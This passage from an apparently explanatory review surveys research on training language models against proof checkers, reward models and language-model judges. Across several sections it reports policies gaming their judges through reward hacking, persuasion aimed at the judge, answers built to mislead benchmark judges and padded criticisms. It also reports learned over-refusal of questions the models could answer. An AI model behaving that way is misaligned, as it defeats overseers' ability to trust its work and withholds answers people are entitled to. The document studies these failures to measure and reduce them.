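|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after training | 85.6% | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| OLMo3-7B before training | 28.3% | 65.0% | 81.0% |
| OLMo3-7B after training | 93.5% | 95.4% | 96.2% |

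Qwen's results fit Yue and colleagues' account. Training greatly improved its first attempt, but with 16 attempts the untrained model did slightly better. The untrained figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which makes a model favor more likely words. At the training temperature of 1, the untrained model got only 20.6% on its first attempt. Lowering the temperature therefore raised accuracy half as much as training did.

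OLMo does not fit so well. After training, it solved more problems on the first attempt than it had solved in 16 attempts before. More attempts before training might have closed the gap, but training clearly made previously rare solutions common.

Other researchers replied that the training Yue and colleagues had studied was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it was given. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model could then solve problems that combined more than two. Training it to imitate correct solutions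 to the two-operation problems did not have this effect.

The dispute is partly about whether a new combination of existing skills counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. The starting model already had a positive probability of producing the solution, as the theory requires, but in practice the trained model has gained an ability.

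When $k$ is large, pass@k can also overstate the starting model's ability. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem have about a 63% chance of including the right answer. A high pass@k therefore doesn't prove that the model could reach the answer by reasoning.

A model's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict how accurate it can become, either. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo-2 that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems. After training with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. In their experiments, even correct rewards hardly helped early in pretraining. They became effective later, before random rewards had much effect.

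### Training against a proof checker

Proof checkers are the clearest case of a judge that can recognize success but couldn't achieve it. Lean checks each step of a formal proof against fixed rules, regardless of how the proof was found. The part of Lean that does this checking cannot find proofs itself.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cite, learned from this signal. According to Google DeepMind's 2024 account, a language model proposes proof steps and the system searches through combinations of them. When Lean accepts a proof, training reinforces the steps that led to it. That year, AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

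The policy became far better at finding proofs than Lean, which judged them, but only in the sense that the simulated robot outperformed the people who rated its backflips. Lean could distinguish every accepted proof from a faulty one. It did not limit the proofs in practice because it made no errors that the policy could exploit.

Such a system can learn only if it sometimes succeeds. A prover that finds no proof of a hard theorem gets the same reward for every attempt and learns nothing from them. AlphaProof worked around this during the contest by generating variations of each problem and training on those it could prove until it found a full solution. This was possible because an exact checker can score attempted proofs of any formal statement, including statements that no person has written a proof for.

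According to *Checking the Checkers*, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a translation accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them, and a policy can still earn the reward without solving the intended problem. People translated the problems for AlphaProof's contest entries by hand.

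Such mistakes are common in existing benchmarks. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. A mistranslated problem may do little harm when a model is just practicing proofs, since proving a different theorem is still practice. But it matters much more when the proof is supposed to settle whether an answer to the original question is right. One system that translated answers into formal statements and then tried to prove them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

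## Training against language-model judges

Most of what people ask language models to write has no reference answer, unit test or formal proof, so the judge is usually a reward model or a prompted language model. To study how training against such a judge affects a policy, researchers usually choose a setting where they can also measure true quality. They keep that measure out of the reward and track it alongside the judge's score during training.

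### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized against a proxy, using either best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

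They described the curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The best-of-$n$ formula came from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

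Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.09, the peak is at a distance of about 10, with a gain of 0.93. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.075 moves the peak to about 20 and raises the gain to 1.51, so a slightly more robust reward model can support much more training. In the experiments, larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. More data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

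Normally distributed noise would not cause this decline, and neither would the light-tailed, independent errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was fitted to. For example, if longer answers were better in its data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

The gold model was correct by definition, so the curves leave out any mistakes by the labeler.

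Later work found the same pattern without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality. Combining several reward models helps only partly because they share errors, as *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes, and these errors can then pass to the policy.

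The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$,

$$\text{gain in quality}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, moving further from the starting model is useless without more comparisons, and the returns to more comparisons diminish quickly. If $p$ is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the comparison limit by a factor of only about 1.4.

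This theorem is close to a mathematical version of the ceiling argument. It relies on the strong assumptions that the starting model has no tendency to favor better answers and that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another. These assumptions exclude the two main ways a policy could go beyond its signal, by drawing on the starting model's knowledge or by generalizing between answers.

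The formula nevertheless fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The fit was slightly worse but still close when random noise reversed a third of the labels, which suggests that systematic gaps in a judge are a bigger problem than random disagreement. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted about as well as growth proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

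### One judge that worked and twelve pairings that did not

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez et al., 2025) reports the most encouraging result with a prompted judge. GPT-4o scored 42% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest in solving integrals, but was used to judge a 7-billion-parameter model that already scored 50%. It marked each proposed answer correct or incorrect, given the problem but no reference solution. After training with GRPO, the trained model averaged 67% and was still improving when the experimenters stopped because of the cost.

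*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a very different result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wang trained two small policies against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points at any checkpoint in any pairing. For example, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

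| | Integration | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| How a judge can check an answer | Differentiate it | Work through the problem again |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters |
| Policy | 7 billion parameters, already trained on a stronger model's reasoning | 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters |
| Accuracy before training | 50% | 33% or 61% |
| KL penalty | Not specified | None |
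| Length of training | Stopped while accuracy was rising | 150 to 250 steps |
| Test set | 20 problems | 200 problems |
| Largest average gain | 17 points | 3.7 points |

Ease of checking may explain the difference. Checking an integral by differentiating it is usually much easier than finding it, but a judge of a word problem has to work out what the question means and redo the arithmetic. Wang's judges also had to answer yes or no without writing out any working first. The strongest judge accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

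A policy can still learn to exploit its judge when solutions are easy to check. Simonds and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic, yet the policy learned to exploit the judge under three of the four judging prompts. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, training went about as well as with an exact checker.

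The judge's ability to reason probably matters too. In a controlled comparison, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with judges that reasoned before their verdict scored well with a separate, stronger judge, while policies trained with judges that did not reason scored poorly. However, the successful policies had partly learned to write answers that mislead judges in general, including those used in popular benchmarks. A high score from a second language model is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a match with a known answer.

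The policies also differed in how much they could improve. Training on true rewards raised the accuracy of Wang's larger policy by only 5.4 points, so even a perfect judge would not have produced close to a 17-point improvement with the same training recipe. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points from true rewards, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve. The integration model had already trained on long chains of reasoning, and it may have had much more ability for training to elicit.

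A KL penalty seems a less likely explanation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like early stopping. Early stopping would not have helped here, because Wang checked accuracy every 5 or 10 steps and never found a substantial gain. Longer training might still have lowered accuracy, but the integration run ended too early to show whether it would.

The integration result is also less certain than it looks, because the exam had 20 problems and a 17-point gain is between three and four of them. The experimenters generated 9,000 practice problems as variants of integration problems like those on the exam, so the test was fairly close to the training data. The gain is still plausible, but it may not carry over to a broader range of mathematics.

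The comparison also depends on how answers are generated. Wang's main figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. When he sampled answers at random instead, 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter judge had raised accuracy by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 points for the larger one. The policies had concentrated their probability on answers they already favored, an effect known as *sharpening*. Training with true rewards had the same effect early on. The judge therefore improved the accuracy of sampled answers, but greedy answers were hardly more accurate than before.

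The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but neither shows a policy performing better than its judge could distinguish. GPT-4o's 42% is its score at solving integrals, but training depends on how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. The policy became better than its judge at solving integrals, just as the robot became better at backflips than the people who rated it.

### What predicts how far a policy fools its judge

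To test whether a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy, Wang compared the gap between judge and policy with the judge's discrimination alone. He set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
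|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The OLMo 1B judge began with a $J$ of 0.37. Once it accepted 99% of wrong answers, its $J$ could be at most 0.01, even if it accepted every right answer. Rad and colleagues' guarantee for judges with a positive $J$ did not apply, because the policy changed its answers until the judge could hardly distinguish right ones from wrong ones.

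Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC before training were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between the capability gap and how deeply judges were fooled was only −0.30 and could easily be chance. In two comparisons that Wang specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the pairing with the larger gap, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap protected the judge. But with only 12 pairings, which share policies and judges, he could not formally establish that AUC is the better predictor.

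A judge's AUC only partly explains how easily a policy can fool it. On the larger policy's answers, a Llama judge and a small Qwen3 judge both had an AUC of about 0.70, but the policy fooled the Qwen3 judge sooner and to a greater degree. This is consistent with Dorner and colleagues' result that AUC doesn't determine what happens among the answers a judge scores highest.

The study also provides little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Gao and colleagues varied the policy's size instead, and found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting model as the smaller policy's did. They tried only two sizes, and they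 warn that policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow this trend.

### Adding an opponent

If the outcome depends on how well the reward signal distinguishes good answers from bad, a developer can try to improve that during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate between two copies of the policy. One copy solves a mathematics problem, and the other criticizes the solution. A weaker judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. If six of its eight sampled verdicts favor the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training updates the same network for both roles, while the judge stays fixed.

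The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that but soon exceeded it.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. This percentage isn't comparable with the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments, which is measured from the labeler's accuracy. Measured from the judge's accuracy of 66.7%, training with the judge alone closes 56% of the gap and training with debate closes 76%.

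The critic helped more after the policy's accuracy had peaked. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which, like $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one at chance. With the judge alone, this correlation fell steadily and the policy's accuracy declined, even as its reward rose. Adding a critic kept the correlation stable for much longer and held accuracy near its peak. This matters because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

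Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. The experimenters cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But the policies also behaved differently. The solver trained with the judge alone came to rely on persuasion aimed directly at the judge in nearly every answer, while the debate-trained solver did not show these tactics late in training.

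A second experiment used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its visible response limited to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic made the judge more reliable and the policy more accurate, and letting the solver reply to the critic improved both further. With the reply, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with only a critic. The reply had not helped with the normal judge, which had stayed reliable without it.

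Debate works by changing what the judge can distinguish. If the critic points out an error the judge would have missed, the judge may reject the flawed solution and still accept a sound one, so training can favor the sound one. Some of the policy's own knowledge thus enters the reward, which is a gain over a judge working alone. But the policy still learns from the judge's verdicts, so if the judge can't tell a valid criticism from an invalid one, the reward won't separate them either. The results show that debate improves the judge's discrimination, but they don't show a policy surpassing it.

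Another of their experiments suggests that the judge was still the bottleneck. When the experimenters trained the critic with known answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could recognize errors, but much of that ability was not reflected in the reward.

Critics can exploit judges as well. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably teach them to exploit the judge. They also caution that on subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from persuasive ones.

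### Why accuracy alone is a poor guide

Developers often choose a judge by its benchmark accuracy, which can mislead them in several ways. For example, Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when a judge gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them correctly. They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model to define true quality. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset, and made another by compressing the strong model's scores without changing their order.

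| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scores ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate models worked better than the true scores. With longer training, however, quality under the less accurate models leveled off sooner and could decline.

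The first and third rows also show that the model fitted to the dataset's answers scores much better on the dataset but worse on the answers the policy writes. A benchmark built from other models' answers would rank it higher, but Razin and colleagues found that such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance isn't enough either. In a further experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the most variable scores increased its own reward the most, but that model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. Across the six reward models in the first experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gain in true quality better than either alone. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model may give widely different scores to one policy's answers and similar scores to another's.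 For best-of-$n$ selection, by contrast, a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

An earlier experiment suggested that high reward-model accuracy might even be harmful. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. The researchers suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting.

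The evidence for a paradox is weak. The models that measured true quality were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models, so their errors could have changed which policy looked best. The experimenters also picked the top results from many combinations of reward model and training length, which makes a lucky run in the middle of the range more likely. Reward variance explains only some of the results. The most successful reward model gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

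The form of the judge's verdict also matters. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on open-ended medical and scientific questions, where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. If one answer barely meets a criterion and another meets it very well, a true-or-false judge gives them the same mark. Ratings of 6 and 9 would be no more accurate by a pass-or-fail standard, but GRPO can use the difference to reinforce the better answer.

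Ratings reduced the number of tied rewards in all eight settings. With the stronger of two judges, they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, despite making the judge less accurate in every setting. With the weaker judge, they improved accuracy in most settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Across both judges, ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, compared with 8 expected by chance, and many of the differences were small. Another language model scored the final answers, so these results depend on its judgment too.

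Accuracy and usefulness did go together when Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the judge's output. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the most accurate verdicts in five of eight. The advantage was greatest for the weaker judge, and they suggest that a mistaken explanation may lead it to a mistaken verdict. Asking for the explanation first may therefore help only if the explanation is reliable.

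## What a trained model takes over from its judge's mistakes

Most experiments with language-model judges track whether accuracy rises or falls. They don't show which of a judge's mistakes the policy will repeat on new questions, or whether the policy also learns any of what the judge knows. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Liang Yue and Eric Vance studied both with 814 training runs on factual questions, such as naming a country's current or former capital.

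### Learning when to answer

Yue and Vance used GRPO to train two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer from memory or say "I don't know". A model got a reward of 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run lasted 120 steps on 750 questions, with a KL penalty, and ended with a test on about 750 new questions.

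In some runs, the judge was an answer key, which checks for accepted strings. In others, it was one of five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that an answer was right. Other runs used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 or a judge that was given the reference answer. In another group of runs, the experimenters chose by hand where the judge would err.

At first, the open judges used a threshold of 50%, which was too lenient. They accepted most answers, including many wrong ones, and the policies trained with them learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, they raised it until a judge accepted only about 35% of the starting model's answers and rejected many that it rated as probably right.

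### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy often memorized it, but only for that question. Judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

A test with planted errors gave the same result. The experimenters used a hash function, which gives each question-answer pair a fixed but effectively random result, to reward 35% of all possible wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions earned the reward. On new questions the figure was 35–36%, the rate expected by chance.

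Training with lenient judges was still harmful because the models never learned to abstain. After training with one such judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

The judge's knowledge hardly carried over either. Knowledge transfer is harder to measure, because a policy can raise its score without learning any facts by abstaining when it is unsure. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a baseline built from its starting model. They sampled 32 answers to each new question from the starting model and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed with its usual answer, as often as the trained policy did. A policy that had learned from its judge which answers to trust should score higher than this baseline.

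They also trained policies on a reward that used no outside information and favored the answer that most of the starting model's own samples gave. The table shows changes per 100 new questions, and the last column gives the difference in score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Score compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
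| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.3 |
| Judge shown the reference | 1.9 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| Model's own vote | 0.8 | 1.1 | −1.4 |

None of the knowledgeable judges clearly beat the rule. Their knowledge added between 0.4 and 1.2 corrected answers per 100 questions compared with training on the model's own vote.

Training with the answer key still raised Qwen's score on PopQA, one of the three question sets, from 65.3 to 71.4. But most of the gain came from learning to do in one attempt what the starting model could already do with 32 samples and a vote.

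Facts are probably an unfavorable case for learning from a judge. Knowing that Belgrade was the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help with the capital of Austria-Hungary, whereas one method of addition works for every sum. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the gains from exact rewards carried over to new problems. So the figure of about one answer per hundred is weak evidence of how well a model can learn skills from a judge.

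The form of an answer was an exception even here. When Llama trained with the OLMo judge on another question set, it began to answer in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers, and it can apply this habit to any question. Of its answers to new questions that it had previously got wrong, about a third were now right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key.

### Verdicts on a kind of question

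The judges were especially likely to reject right answers about the capitals of former states. Llama's training questions included 17 about such capitals, and it answered 12 of them correctly before training. One strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, below its 98% threshold.

Yue and Vance then tested the policy on the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, it refused to name 98% of those former states' capitals, but only 1% of the present-day ones.

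Strictness explains part of this loss. Policies that were trained with the answer key plus random rejections, and that abstained about equally often, refused 54% of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, the experimenters ran no judge during training. They copied another strict judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those 12 verdicts.

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | New former capitals refused by Llama | New former capitals refused by Qwen |
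|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

They repeated the test for Llama with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key. When the grader rejected all 12 answers instead of accepting them, the policy's refusal rate on new questions about former capitals rose from 5% to 90%. It abstained on only 6–8% of ordinary test questions in both cases. There were only three runs of each kind, but every run with the 12 rejections refused the former-capital questions far more often than any run without them.

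The effect wasn't limited to former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the starting model had almost always answered correctly. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Yue and Vance put different errors on one scale by dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

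| Error in the reward | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewards wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Copies a strict judge's rejections | 26% |
| Rewards long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

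An error spreads if the policy can predict it from the question or from the form of its own answer.

### Better than the judge on some questions, worse on others

A policy trained by a single judge can avoid most of that judge's mistakes on one kind of question and repeat them on another. The strict OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's right answers about present-day capitals, but the policy it trained refused only 5% of the questions Llama had answered correctly. On former states, the judge rejected 84% of the right answers and the policy refused 89% of the questions, including 62% of those where the judge would have accepted the right answer. Qwen usually refused a smaller share of questions about former capitals than its strict judge rejected, but it still refused 31–58% of those where the judge accepted the right answer.

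The policy seems to treat similar questions alike, much as the student does in Lang and colleagues' theory of how a student corrects its teacher's labels. If the judge accepts most answers to one kind of question, its occasional rejections have little effect. If it rejects most of them, the policy tends to stop answering that kind of question altogether. When the policy can't predict which answers will pass, it earns the most reward by answering every question of that kind if more than half the answers pass, and none otherwise. This incentive can't be the full explanation, because a simple rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

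Generalization is therefore a less reassuring reply to the argument that the judge's verdicts set a ceiling on the policy. It let the policy avoid scattered mistakes, so the verdicts did not limit it there. But when the mistakes formed a pattern, generalization spread them to answers that the judge itself would have accepted.

The policy retained its knowledge of the capitals. When the experimenters blocked it from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former capitals it had refused, and Qwen for 90%. Some other runs lost knowledge. On one question set, the answer key wrongly rejected more than a third of right answers, and four of six Qwen runs ended up abstaining on every question. When forced to answer, those four were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the starting model.

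A developer could easily miss a lost category. Policies trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. The judge mainly changed which questions the policy refused, so overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal. At a more moderate setting, one judge cut Llama's wrong answers to a third of their level under the lenient threshold, with almost the same score, but the policy also refused 42% of the former capitals it knew (10% to 68% across individual runs).

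Yue and Vance recommend taking answers that the starting model gives consistently and counting, before training, how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. For Llama, the counts ranked reasonably well which kinds the model would lose under strict judges, but they were little use at the more moderate setting.

### Panels of judges share their errors

A majority vote among several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A panel of five judges separated right from wrong answers better than any of its members, with an AUC of 0.90 for Llama's answers and 0.96 for Qwen's. But at the strictest setting, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers, and the policies trained with it refused 95% and 85% of the new former capitals. A panel could help by making such a strict threshold unnecessary. At a looser setting, it would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but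 Yue and Vance didn't train a policy at that setting.

Other studies have measured how much judges' errors overlap. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel contains about as much independent information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested five open models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. This figure describes the statistical precision of the panel and doesn't predict the accuracy of its majority vote.

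Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate on a set of answer pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding weaker open models to a panel of frontier models roughly doubled its effective size, to the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three strongest models, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so greater independence doesn't always make up for using weaker judges.

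In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found even less independence among nine judges from seven model families. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had answered each question. On the main dataset, the panel agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have agreed about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but they would still all push a policy in the same direction.

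The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others, although a developer would need true labels to know which judge was best. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. At the correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

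### Replacing the judge with the model's own vote

If the policy gains so little from its judge's knowledge, it may not need a judge for this task. In the runs that rewarded the model's own vote, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question before training. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was treated as correct. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

Across six combinations of model and question set, this averaged 0.2 points below the real answer key (95% interval −1.1 to 0.7). The policies refused only about a tenth of the former capitals they had known. However, Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher than the vote on average, and the judge that saw the reference scored 3.1 points higher.

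The vote worked badly when the model was confidently wrong. On one question set, Qwen's answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. The reward therefore trained it to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points lower than it did with the answer key. Requiring 27 agreeing samples fixed this, but finding the right cutoff requires some labeled questions.

These results come from small models, short training runs and brief factual answers. They also depend on the KL penalty. Without it, two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy on new questions, so wrong verdicts on some questions can affect answers to others. Yue and Vance also looked for blind spots in how judges score open-ended requests, but the rejections did not cluster by category, so they could not test whether such patterns spread in those requests.

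### Traits that pass through scores

A judge can also influence a policy through preferences unrelated to the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire another model's preference for an animal by training on number sequences the other model generated. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found a similar effect when the judge wrote nothing. A neutral Qwen model wrote the number sequences, and a copy prompted to love a certain animal judged them. The judge preferred the sequence whose probability rose most when it had the animal prompt instead of a neutral one. DPO on these pairs moved the policy's stated preference toward the judge's animal, and reversing the labels moved it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

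*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested this with GRPO. The policies, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to each list, not a rating of its quality. Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and measured how far the two policies' preferences moved apart.

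The trait passed to the policy in 18 of 46 valid conditions. The odds of one animal's name over the other's typically differed by only about 7% between the paired policies. The animals the policies actually named rarely changed, and no change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In two conditions, the experimenters removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, and the transfer disappeared.

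The judges' preferences were visible in ordinary features of the text. A judge tended to favor invented words that shared letters with its animal's name, and it favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal.

Judges that favored rude or harsh answers also influenced how some policies described themselves. The largest final effect, for harshness, was 0.95 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures variation between training runs, so this figure shows that the effect was consistent, not that behavior changed much. The policy's implied choices moved by at most one percentage point. In two of the 12 conditions, the policy ended up moving away from the trait its judge favored.

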